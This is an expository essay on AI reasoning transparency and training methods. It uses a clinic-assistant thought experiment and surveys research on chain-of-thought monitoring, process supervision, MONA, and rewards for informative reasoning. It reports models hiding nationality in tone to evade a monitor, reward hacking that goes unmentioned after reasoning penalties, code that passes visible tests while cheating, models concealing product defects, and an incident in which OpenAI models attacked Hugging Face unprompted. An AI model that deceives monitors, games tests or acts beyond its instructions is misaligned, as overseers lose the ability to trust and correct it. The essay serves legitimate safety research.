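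These tests measure ability, and a model that can write in alternating capitals on request may never choose to hide anything. Concealing a plan while carrying it out is also harder than changing capital letters. To find out what models ordinarily reveal, OpenAI ran other tests in which a second model reads Astra's chain of thought and tries to detect some property of its behaviour. The second model detected less from Astra's chains of thought than from Sol's, mostly because Astra's are shorter and often omit the evidence. In several tests the gap largely closed when the researchers compared chains of thought of equal length. This fits an earlier finding in *Monitoring Monitorability* that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor.

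Length didn't explain everything. In a test with health questions, Astra's answers shifted when it was given information about a patient's opinion, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that looked independent of that opinion. The reasoning was readable but misleading about the cause, although nobody had asked Astra to disguise anything. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did, so a person who read only the chain of thought could miss something that Astra told the user.

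Most of Astra's reasoning is still in understandable language. AISI found it more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases, though some of these would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context. Current models' written reasoning is reasonably readable, but it doesn't reliably show what influenced them and leaves out more than it used to. These tests show much less about whether a weaker reader could check a difficult argument.

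### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that Astra used a technique called recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, explains that such a network sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. If a network has *L* layers and runs a block of *b* of them *r* times, its depth is

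*L* + (*r* − 1)*b*.

A network with 100 layers that runs a block of 20 of them six times has a depth of 200. It could solve the box puzzle with four notes instead of nine. Developers like the technique because it saves computing power, by 50% to 90% in some studies Kahn mentions.

Many safety researchers were alarmed. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Ryan Greenblatt, whose comments appear in *Astra is hard to monitor*, thought it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He recognised that Astra's use of the technique seemed limited, but he worried most that developers would extend it until models did almost all their reasoning in activations, where nobody could read it. Others feared that rival companies would copy OpenAI and go further.

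Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He agreed that monitoring was getting harder, but said the reasons didn't depend on the architecture. He said models have become more capable without written reasoning and better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that they also mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise those messages, which, in his view, makes it harder to keep the reasoning free of training pressure. Some critics were partly reassured, including Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report "very bad if true" but said afterwards that the design was less bad than he had assumed.

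*Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that OpenAI uses little recurrence but doubts the company's explanation. According to the paper, Astra's general abilities would suggest a time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning, not 30, so something else probably changed.

If the horizon, measured in minutes of human work, grew in proportion to depth, doubling the depth would only double the horizon, so the loops alone would poorly explain an eightfold rise. But nobody has shown that it does, and a little extra depth might make some new shortcuts possible. OpenAI's November study partly supports each side, since it found that both pretraining and architecture matter. The best evidence would come from training two versions of a model on the same data, one with loops and one without, and comparing what each can do before it writes any text.

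It would be more worrying if OpenAI were right, because leaving out a loop is much easier for a developer than giving up the general improvements that make models useful. Both sides want to preserve readable reasoning. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers to evaluate monitorability and report the results. Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo were also authors, and Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to help create an industry standard.

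### Who answers for a decision that nobody can follow?

In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter open *Suspicious Minds* (2026) with this incident and others like it. They argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that people must not give up the ability to scrutinise AI in order to make it more capable.

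A smaller case shows why accountability might depend on reasoning. Suppose B falsely tells the patient that the clinic has cancelled her blood test, and she misses it. Her record may have contained an error, a manager may have told B to free up appointments by any means, or B may have worked out that its attendance figures would improve if unreliable patients had no appointments to miss. The message is the same in each case, but the clinic should correct the record in the first, discipline the manager in the second and stop using B in the third.

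This reason for wanting legible reasoning passes the strict test. Even if a legible system and an illegible one gave the same output on every input, only the legible one would leave a record that helped people assign responsibility. The patient might value that record even though it did not prevent the mistake.

One reply is that the law could make the clinic pay for any harm B causes, even if no one knows what B was thinking, as it sometimes makes manufacturers pay for defective products without proof of carelessness. That would compensate the patient and give the clinic a reason to be careful. But it wouldn't show the clinic what to fix, or alert other clinics that their copies of B might do the same thing.

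Accountability also requires the readable text to be accurate. If B's chain of thought gave a faulty record as the cause when the real cause was its attendance score, investigators might clear the system and accuse whoever kept the records. They would be better off knowing they had no explanation than believing a false one.

Readers also need access to the reasoning text. OpenAI hides it from users and offers summaries instead, but during AISI's tests of Astra these were often missing, with gaps of up to 80% on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. A developer may therefore be able to follow a decision that the patient, her lawyer and the regulator cannot.

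## Can training on outputs alone teach a way of thinking?

If few people can follow how an assistant reaches its decisions, the clinic might hope to get the right way of thinking indirectly, by scoring its messages and letting training do the rest. There is a short argument that this can't work for a process preference in the strict sense:

1. In output-only training, the score depends only on outputs. Developers usually express it as a loss, a measure of error that training tries to reduce: *L* = E[ℓ(*f(x)*)]. Here ℓ is the penalty for an output, and E means the average over the training inputs.
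2. If two networks compute the same *f*, they get the same penalty on every input and therefore have the same loss.
3. So the score gives training no reason to prefer one of them, however differently they compute *f*.

*AudioRSI* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about sound recordings, describes the same limitation, which is that a lucky guess gets the same reward as careful analysis of the recording.

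Adding hours on a 12-hour clock is a simple example. Three hours after ten o'clock, it is one o'clock. One program looks up the answer in a table that covers all 12 × 12 = 144 possible questions. Another adds three hours to ten o'clock by putting the hand at ten and turning it through three twelfths of a circle. Both get all 144 questions right, so a teacher who saw only their answers would have to give them the same mark, even if she wanted her pupils to understand clocks.

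### Training still settles on some process

The argument doesn't show that training picks a process at random. Training changes each weight *w* according to how the loss responds to it:

∂*L*/∂*w* = E[ℓ′(*f(x)*) · ∂*f(x)*/∂*w*].

Two networks with the same outputs have the same ℓ′, but ∂*f(x)*/∂*w*, the effect of a small change in a weight on the output, depends on the network's internal structure. Two imperfect networks with identical scores can therefore change differently at the next training step, and training can reach some processes more easily than others from a given starting point.

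Developers also often add a penalty for large weights, called weight decay, which makes the loss *L* + λ‖*w*‖². This penalty depends on the weights, so it can favour one of two networks with the same *f*. It may help to explain "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, starts to get new ones right. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) reviews one explanation, that a general rule can produce equally confident answers with smaller weights. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) argues that Bayesian learning can also favour one algorithm over another that computes the same function, because small errors affect the two algorithms' outputs differently.

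In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. They reported that the networks all reached perfect accuracy but learned different methods. In the "clock" method, a network places both numbers on a circle and adds their angles. In the "pizza" method, it finds the midpoint between the two numbers and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. For example, on a 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 add up to 4, as do 12 and 4, and the midpoint of each pair lies in the direction of 2.

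The pizza method has trouble with opposite numbers. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, but so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, which have a different sum. The networks avoided this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When the researchers left one network a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, but with three circles it was 91.4%. Which method a network learned depended on its width and on how much it used attention, a mechanism for combining information from different parts of the input.

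Later work disputes this interpretation. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, which narrows down the answer with several rough checks and combines the results. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then compared hundreds of trained networks and found almost the same internal structure in the supposed clocks and pizzas. Even a "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published turned out to contain a pizza. Only networks that received the two numbers side by side, without combining them first, had a clearly different structure.

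Whether two networks think in the same way therefore depends partly on the level of detail at which they are compared. Sager and colleagues found that different training rules led to the same algorithm for clock addition, but spread it over the equivalent of about 154 of 256 neurons in one case and 254 in the other. The patient presumably doesn't care how many neurons an assistant uses. If she objects to it having a detailed model of her, she has to describe her objection in terms that ignore the number of neurons but still distinguish an assistant that has such a model from one that doesn't.

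Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) give a less disputed example in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. They trained language models to work out the order of a few objects after a long series of shuffles. The models consistently learned one of two methods. Both combine neighbouring shuffles into larger ones, but one first computes whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders. A model's architecture and starting weights had the most influence on which method it learned, though reordering the training examples was sometimes enough to change it.

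The researchers could also influence which method a model learned. Models that first practised the odd-or-even question went on to learn the method that uses it. Their training scored only outputs, so output-only training can teach a way of thinking if developers choose the right exercises. But developers need other evidence to tell whether it worked, because either method can produce a high final score.

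Guessing how a model thinks from its answers can easily go wrong. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a finding about how the language model Llama-3.1-8B works out problems such as which month comes six months after August. The model reuses its mechanism for ordinary base-10 addition for months, weekdays and hours, instead of having a separate clock-like mechanism for each. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* proposes that training often does the opposite, producing several mechanisms for a concept that needs only one.

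If the clinic trains a language model on good reminders, it might get System A, because writing a reminder takes little more than the medical facts. But the model will already have learned a lot about people from human writing, and training may draw on that knowledge. The clinic could try to rule out System B by testing its assistant on unusual patients, limiting its computation, or checking its behaviour for signs of B's process.

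### Testing on rare cases

Suppose the teacher holds back 44 of the 144 clock questions until the exam. A pupil who only memorised the other 100 answers will fail on the new questions, but one who learned to turn the hand will not. The exam distinguishes the two pupils because they no longer compute the same *f*.

The clinic can do the same if B's messages sometimes differ from A's. Suppose that B sends an alarming message to one patient in 10,000. If the clinic tests *n* patients at random, the chance of seeing at least one such message is

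1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*.

This is about 10% for 1,000 patients and 95% for 30,000. The clinic would do better to invent patients who are especially easy to frighten, but it could never be sure it had found every difference. As *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* notes, no general procedure can decide whether two programs compute the same function. A particular network may have a finite number of possible inputs, but far too many to try.

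The score also has to penalize B for the difference. If the clinic rewards attendance and the alarming message increases it, adding more anxious patients to the training data will teach the assistant to be more like B.

System C is harder to detect this way, because its reasoning may be unreadable and still correct on every patient. Difficult cases would count against C only if readable reasoning worked better on them. The less desirable process sometimes fails first. In the shuffling experiment, both kinds of model did well on sequences of about the length they had trained on, but those using the odd-or-even shortcut generally failed sooner as the sequences grew longer. But the process people prefer may not be the more reliable one. B's detailed knowledge of patients might help it most in the cases where A has the least information.

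### Making a process too expensive

Developers can also limit what a system may use, or charge it for what it uses:

*L* = E[ℓ(*f(x)*) + λ · cost(*c(x)*)].

This is no longer strictly output-only training, because the score now depends on the computation. But developers only have to measure the amount of computation, without understanding it.

In the clock example, a memory limit would rule out the table if the clock were large enough. A table for adding times to the minute over a full day needs 1,440 × 1,440 entries, or about two million, whereas the rule for turning the hand hardly grows. In the shuffling experiment, following 100 shuffles one at a time would take 100 layers, but repeatedly combining them in pairs takes only seven. A network with 20 layers can't use the first method, regardless of what its training rewards.

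In the clinic case, limiting computing time works best against B's forty trials. If the assistant only has enough time to write one message, it can't test forty framings on a model of the patient, but A still has time for its simpler job. However, if the search already happened during training, the limit would not remove what B learned from it.

How likely C is depends on what the developers limit. A penalty for each written word encourages the assistant to do more of its computation in its activations, which makes C more likely. Limiting the number of layers makes C less likely, because long calculations then have to pass through text, though that text need not be readable. A general limit on computation could rule out both A and C if readable and unreadable reasoning take about the same amount of computation.

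The same approach might prevent mind crime. If Bostrom and Shulman are right that significant consciousness requires significant computation, a small enough computing budget would make it impossible to simulate a patient who can suffer. But nobody knows how small that budget would have to be, and an assistant that designs drugs or plans a city's transport may need far more computation than one that writes reminders.

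### Traces in errors and timing

Two processes that give the same final answers may still leave different traces. In the pizza method, a network's confidence in the right answer on a 12-hour clock is proportional to

|cos(π(*a* − *b*)/12)|,

at least on a single circle. This is 1 when the two numbers are equal and 0 when they are six hours apart. With several circles the answers can all be right while some of this pattern survives in the confidence. The shuffling models gave themselves away early in training. Those that learned the shortcut first got good at predicting whether the final order was odd or even, and only later at predicting the order itself.

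Strictly, systems that differ in such ways don't have the same *f* if *f* includes everything an observer can measure. The clinic has been scoring too little of the output. It could record how long B takes, for instance, and might notice that forty trials take much longer than one, in which case it could penalise slow answers.

Traces are more useful as evidence for an investigator than as a target for training, because training could remove the trace and leave the process. B might run its trials simultaneously on forty processors, or overnight before the clinic asks for a message. C might also leave a trace if it solved long problems without writing enough to account for the solution. Penalising C for this could teach it to add plausible text, and A, which does use its text, would gain nothing.

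### Right answers for the wrong reasons

So far, A and B have mostly had the same score. In practice, though, a system's process usually affects how often it succeeds, so output-only training can favour processes that succeed more often. The question is how strongly it favours them, and whether they are the processes people want.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback, using school mathematics. One model imitated step-by-step solutions that people had written. Another repeatedly wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those with the right final answer. Human raters then checked the steps in a sample of solutions with correct answers.

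| Training | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors among correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written steps | 22.3% | 11.4% |

The final answers were almost equally good, but the model trained on final answers made more mistakes in the steps leading to them. In one solution, it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still correctly calculated how many face masks a man needs. The raters often disagreed, and the ranges for the two error rates overlap (7.9% to 31.7%, and 4.8% to 18.0%), so the size of the gap is uncertain.

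Another result was more encouraging for output-only training. The researchers trained a separate model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, but they matched the final results, which it was trained on, only 77% of the time. Recognising a good step was apparently easier for the model than solving the problem. When the researchers used its predictions instead of the final answers as the reward, reasoning errors fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

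Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not carry over to other subjects, because bad reasoning in mathematics usually leads to a wrong answer. Manipulating a user, by contrast, can make her report being more satisfied.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, express the same idea as a theorem. Suppose a share *p* of a model's attempts use sound reasoning. Let α be the chance that a sound attempt gets the right answer, β the chance that an unsound one does, and σ the spread of the scores. For the training method they study, the average push towards sound reasoning is

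(1 − *p*)(α − β)/σ.

If sound reasoning succeeds more often (α > β), training makes it more common. They also found this in practice, using another model to judge the reasoning. If α equals β, training favors neither process, as in the original argument. If α is smaller, training makes sound reasoning less common. Suppose the clinic rewards attendance, and A's way of writing reminders brings in 80% of patients while B's brings in 90%. Then α − β is −0.1 for A's process, and training will gradually replace it with B's.

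The gap between α and β also depends on how easy it is to be right by luck. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that models rarely reached correct answers through invalid reasoning in mathematics, where there are many possible answers. When they had to pick the better of two responses, they often chose correctly but gave flawed reasons. Attendance also has only two possible outcomes, so it gives the clinic little evidence of how the assistant chose its message.

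Models can reach correct answers by unsound reasoning in hard mathematics too. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) identifies six ways this happens. One is coincidence, as when someone simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes. Another is the "miracle step", in which the model writes down the right answer after working that doesn't lead to it. When the researchers asked their small model for its 64 most likely answers to such problems without any working, the right one was among them 83% of the time, so it had probably memorised many of the answers. Training on final answers rewards recalling an answer as much as deriving it.

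They then tested leading models of the time on 32 questions that the small model had only got right by unsound reasoning. GPT-5's reasoning was unsound in 4 of 29 cases, and o4-mini's in 12 of 25. The researchers chose these questions to provoke unsound reasoning, so the rates for ordinary problems should be lower.

Output-only training can also make the written reasoning less relevant to the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on 40 puzzle tasks. They cut each chain of thought short at different points and checked whether the model's answer changed. In one 3-billion-parameter model, training reduced the reasoning's effect on the answer in 19 of the 40 tasks. In 17 tasks, the reasoning became less useful to another model working out the answer from that text alone. On many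 tasks, the model's answer was effectively fixed before it wrote any reasoning.

This fits the theorem fairly well. Writing out the reasoning gave a clear advantage where that reasoning remained important or informative, but elsewhere a model trained without writing any did about as well. For the patient who dislikes C, output-only training is therefore likely to produce useful readable reasoning only on problems where the text helps the model succeed. The clinic could grade the reasoning directly, but this might change only what the model writes.

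### What remains if the outputs never differ?

If a process never affects any output, most instrumental preferences about it no longer matter. If a patient dislikes B only because it might frighten her, the clinic can serve her well by training and testing the messages.

The exceptions are worries about other harms, such as the theft of B's stored model of the patient or the lack of a record for investigators. Output-only training doesn't teach a system to avoid these harms, because the score doesn't measure them.

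Intrinsic preferences still apply in full, and the score may even reward mind crime. If the most accurate way to predict patients were to simulate them in enough detail that the simulations could suffer, training for attendance would push B towards doing so, and the attendance figures would show only an improvement.

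## What happens when the reasoning itself is graded?

If the clinic scores only System B's messages, training gives B no reason to stop testing forty framings on a model of the patient. The clinic could also score what B writes before it sends anything. That could mean any of these:

- Grading the steps of the work. B proposes to look up the date of the test, then to draft a reminder, then to send it on Monday morning, and a nurse marks each proposal.
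- Grading the chain of thought. B loses points whenever its working mentions frightening the patient.
- Grading the link between the chain of thought and the message. B gains points when its working makes it easy to predict what it will send, whatever that turns out to be.

### Marking each step of the work

People often trust work before seeing how it turns out. In Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun give the example of the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers expected it to work because they understood the plan and the parts, not because they had seen many similar telescopes succeed.

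Ought, a research organisation, wanted to build AI systems in the same way, by breaking long tasks into short ones that make sense on their own and supervising each directly. To find out whether iron supplements help, a system might clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each describes a randomised trial with a low risk of bias, and only then write a summary. Stuhlmüller and Byun had two main reasons for this approach. Some results, such as the effects of a policy over thirty years, arrive too late to train on. And a system that isn't scored on results isn't rewarded for gaming the measure of them.

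They also expected strong pressure in the other direction. Developers can almost always raise a system's score on a given measure by training all its parts together on the final result. The parts then stop having separate jobs that a person could check.

Training that scores each step is usually called process supervision, and its best-known success was in mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to judge solutions. One kind of judge learned to predict whether a person would call each step correct, as *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) explains. Another learned to predict only whether the final answer was right, so it got credit for approving solutions that were right by luck. In a controlled comparison, where a large model did the marking instead of people, marking each step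 produced the better judge at every amount of data. The gain was roughly 8%.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) presented process supervision as good for safety as well as performance, because rewarding correct steps trains a model to reason in ways "endorsed by humans". OpenAI added that nobody knew how far the result would extend beyond mathematics. The comparison measured how well each judge picked the best of many finished solutions, not how a model would write after long training to score well with that judge.

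Human marks are expensive, so later researchers looked for replacements. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), some automated the marking, some extended it to AI agents, and some trained judges with formal proof-checking tools. It is often unclear whether a single action by an agent is correct, so researchers estimate the action's value from what eventually happens. If a program continues ten times from the same step and succeeds eight times, that step might get a mark of 0.8.

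Marking a step this way judges it by what it leads to, which brings back the problem Ought hoped to avoid. If an alarming phrase makes patients more likely to attend, the clinic's program would give a high mark to the step where B chose it. The marks are more detailed than a single score for attendance, but they reward the same behaviour.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

In *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) exclude later results from the grade. They designed the method to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. When it takes several steps, none of which would earn the high score alone, an overseer can easily miss it.

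Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to choose the action at step *i* that maximises

*r*ᵢ + γ*r*ᵢ₊₁ + γ²*r*ᵢ₊₂ + …,

where *r* is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An early action can therefore earn credit for making a later reward easier to get. MONA replaces all the later terms with a single judgement:

*r*ᵢ + *A*ᵢ.

*A*ᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. Training goes as follows:

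1. The system chooses an action.
2. The overseer scores its immediate merit and its likely usefulness, without using what the action actually led to.
3. Training adjusts the system's weights to make actions with high scores more likely.
4. The system moves on to the next step, and no reward from that step counts towards the earlier action.

The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance.

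In one of the experiments, a language model rewrote each invented loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan after seeing only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

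With ordinary training, the model soon scored higher than was possible without using nationality, but it almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The rewrite described her finances favourably when the application called her Welsh, which meant the loan should be approved, but warned that she had very little money left over when the application was changed only to call her English. Changing the nationalities in the applications made the model's decisions much less accurate, which confirmed that it was relying on nationality.

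The model trained with MONA got roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and changing the nationalities made no difference to it. Both models received the same rewards, and their training differed only in whether the reward for the decision also counted towards the rewrite. Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point. A rewrite that leaks nationality leads to 1 point and an honest one to about 0.7, so ordinary training favours the leak by 0.3. Under MONA, only the monitor scores the rewrite, and it penalises neither version, so leaking gains nothing.

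Farquhar and colleagues also tried computing the approval by letting a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and checking the result, but the leak came back. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a step looks like a good idea without testing how it turns out.

MONA would make it hard for a system to learn a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, which baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant, because no overseer would have approved of it. MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as flattering a user. The researchers advised against using it on the systems of 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited, and recommended studying it for much more capable ones.

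### A proposal is not a thought

Suppose the clinic used MONA to train B, and a nurse approved each of its proposals. B might still spend an hour trying alarming messages on its model of the patient before proposing the plain reminder. The nurse would give this sensible proposal a high mark, but would be grading an output, not the computation that produced it, just as the clinic did when it scored only the final message.

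Smaller steps leave less room for this. Ought also wanted to limit how much uninterpretable computation a system does between steps, which would actually restrict how it thinks. But an AI may need room to think between proposals to solve hard problems, and the more room it has, the less its proposals reveal about its thinking.

Grading proposals also gives the system a reason to impress the grader. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that under MONA an AI still gains by making a human rater believe an action will turn out well. It has no incentive to set up a trick that would benefit it several steps later, but it may learn to make its proposals sound better than they are.

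The approval in MONA is a forecast of consequences, so it isn't strictly process-level feedback. It could be, since the algorithm allows a nurse to give a low mark to "build a profile of the patient" simply because the patient wouldn't want one. That mark would discourage B from proposing a profile, but not from building one without proposing it.

### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

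The chain of thought seems to offer a solution to this problem, because a grader can read the reasoning between proposals. If B writes that a frightening message would work best, the clinic could deduct points immediately.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google's penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that the run was small and not part of any released model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

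If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, it mentioned 89 and left 11 unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, it took 126 at the end, mentioning 80 and leaving 46 unmentioned. Unmentioned cheating would have roughly quadrupled, but anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model discussed hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty is therefore the most likely cause of the change, but this is a single comparison between runs that Google hadn't set up as an experiment.

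Some invented scores show why a penalty might have this effect. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 points on average and a shortcut earns 0.9, but the grader subtracts 0.6 if the reasoning mentions the shortcut. A mentioned shortcut then earns 0.3, less than honest work, while an unmentioned one still earns 0.9. Training can reinforce unmentioned shortcuts only if the model sometimes takes them, and Google's model already left about one in nine shortcuts unmentioned. The same penalty would make a model more honest if it couldn't take a shortcut without writing it out first, so the risk grows as models get better at reasoning without text.

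Google's result fits earlier research summarised in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026). Bowen Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model against a monitor of its chain of thought can teach it to keep misbehaving while making the misbehaviour harder to read. The size of the effect may differ between developers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what their chains of thought show, so they may also learn more easily to leave things out.

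A model may also hide its reasoning without being penalized for it. In one of the loan experiments, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality. It still hid nationality in its tone. The researchers suspect that it already tended to avoid the subject before this training, and that ordinary training reinforced the habit.

### Training on outputs changes the reasoning too

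Training can also change the chain of thought when the score ignores it completely. Suppose a model receives input *x*, writes reasoning *z*, and then produces output *o*. The probability that it writes both is

*P*(*z*, *o* | *x*) = *P*(*z* | *x*) · *P*(*o* | *x*, *z*).

When an output scores well, ordinary reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce it after the same reasoning. It also makes the model more likely to reason that way again, which is how the model learns to reason usefully.

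Now suppose the clinic penalises messages that contain alarming words and never looks at B's reasoning. Reasoning about fear tends to lead to messages with alarming words, so training makes such reasoning rarer. The same weights produce both texts, so a habit of avoiding the word "fear" in messages can also spread to the reasoning. B might still send a short late-night message about "results", which frightens patients without using any alarming words, and its chain of thought would be less likely to explain why.

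Nathaniel Mitrani Hadida and colleagues reported in 2026 that output-only training can make reasoning less transparent in this way, and that the effect can carry over to tasks the model didn't train on. Developers could avoid part of the problem by adjusting only the second factor, but then the model wouldn't learn from its results how to reason better.

Developers also often reward short reasoning because long reasoning is expensive. This favors the steps a model needs to reach the answer over explanation that would only help a reader. Even if a rule bars developers from scoring the content of the chain of thought, several other influences on it remain.

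### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Anwar and colleagues propose training the chain of thought to be informative, without telling the model which thoughts are good or bad. They measure informativeness by mutual information, which here means how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output for a given input.

To estimate it, they have the model respond to the same input *n* times, which gives *n* pairs of reasoning *z* and output *o*. They then compare how probable each output is after its own reasoning with how probable it is, on average, after all *n* pieces of reasoning. The reward for pair *i* is

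*r*ᵢ = (1/|*o*ᵢ|) · [ln *P*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ᵢ) − ln((1/*n*) Σₖ *P*(*o*ᵢ | *x*, *z*ₖ))],

where |*o*ᵢ| is the length of the output.

Suppose B responds four times and sends two gentle messages and two frightening ones. If its reasoning makes the plan clear, a frightening message might have a relative probability of 0.9 after the reasoning from either frightening response and 0.1 after the reasoning from either gentle one. The average is 0.5, so the part in square brackets is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If B's reasoning is the same bland paragraph all four times, the message has the same probability after each, and the reward is ln 1 = 0.

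The researchers cap the reward so that it stops increasing for the most informative quarter of responses. This focuses training on the least informative responses, where a monitor is most likely to fail.

A private code, such as the word "heron" before every frightening message, would also earn this reward. Anwar and colleagues therefore add a penalty when the model's outputs after a piece of reasoning differ too much from what the original model would have produced after the same text. The word "heron" wouldn't have led the original B to write a frightening message, so the penalty discourages inventing the code. It wouldn't remove a code that the original model already used.

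### Repairing three damaged models

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative for different reasons.

They trained the first model, an open one with 120 billion parameters, to write less. A language model then rated how complete and readable its reasoning was. On difficult science questions, training it to write less lowered the rating from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

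The second was a much smaller model that had learned to write code that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, without revealing this to a monitor that read its reasoning. The third answered customers' questions. It had been trained on documents that taught it to conceal product defects and then described a monitor that would have it shut down if its reasoning revealed the concealment. Nobody had rewarded or penalised its reasoning, but the reasoning still became harder to read.

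| | Damaged model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Code that cheats | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Code that really works | 11.2% | 48.6% |
| Denials of a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% |

*Results for the second and third models. Rates of denial are for products that had a defect.*

Together, these figures mean that code that cheated and escaped the monitor fell from about 85% of all solutions to 17%, and undetected denials fell from about 34% to 2%. For the code, most of the drop came from less cheating, and the monitor still missed more than half of the cheating that remained.

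The models' improved behaviour is surprising because the reward takes no account of honesty. Anwar and colleagues explain that reasoning can become more informative if a model reveals what it was already doing, or if it switches to different reasoning that leads to different behaviour. The coding model mostly switched. The researchers had one version of the model write code from the other's reasoning, and found that the improvement came mainly from reasoning that the damaged model would also have turned into correct code. The method doesn't favour honest behaviour as such, so it might worsen a model whose most informative reasoning led to worse behaviour.

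Without the penalty on private codes, the coding model cheated even less often, in 10.7% of cases, but only 20.7% of its code worked. The monitor also wrongly flagged 20.1% of the non-cheating solutions, compared with 3.9% with the penalty.

The researchers then applied the method to models they hadn't damaged. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors got better at predicting from a 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning whether its answer would be safe. So did a probe that read its activations. There is weaker evidence that the reasoning had more effect on the answers. In the large model, the share of chains of thought with at least one passage that clearly changed the answer rose from 41.9% to at most 45.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

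### Teaching a model to mention what influenced it

Reasoning can predict an answer without explaining it. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, train more directly for explanation. They built pairs of tasks identical except for an added influence, such as a suggested answer or a fictional incentive to lie, and trained models to describe its role.

A comparison of three training methods found that all of them generally made it easier for monitors to detect the influence. In the first, a copy of the model received extra guidance on describing the influence, and the model learned to imitate the copy's responses without receiving the guidance itself. In the second, the guided copy gave feedback on responses that the model wrote. The third used reinforcement learning, with language models judging the reasoning and the answer separately.

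Fu and colleagues also show how uncertain such measurements can be. Suppose a model answers "C" 80% of the time when someone suggests C, and 40% of the time when nobody does. With the suggestion, at least half of its C answers must be due to it, but nobody can tell which ones. If *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the two rates, that minimum share is

*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁.

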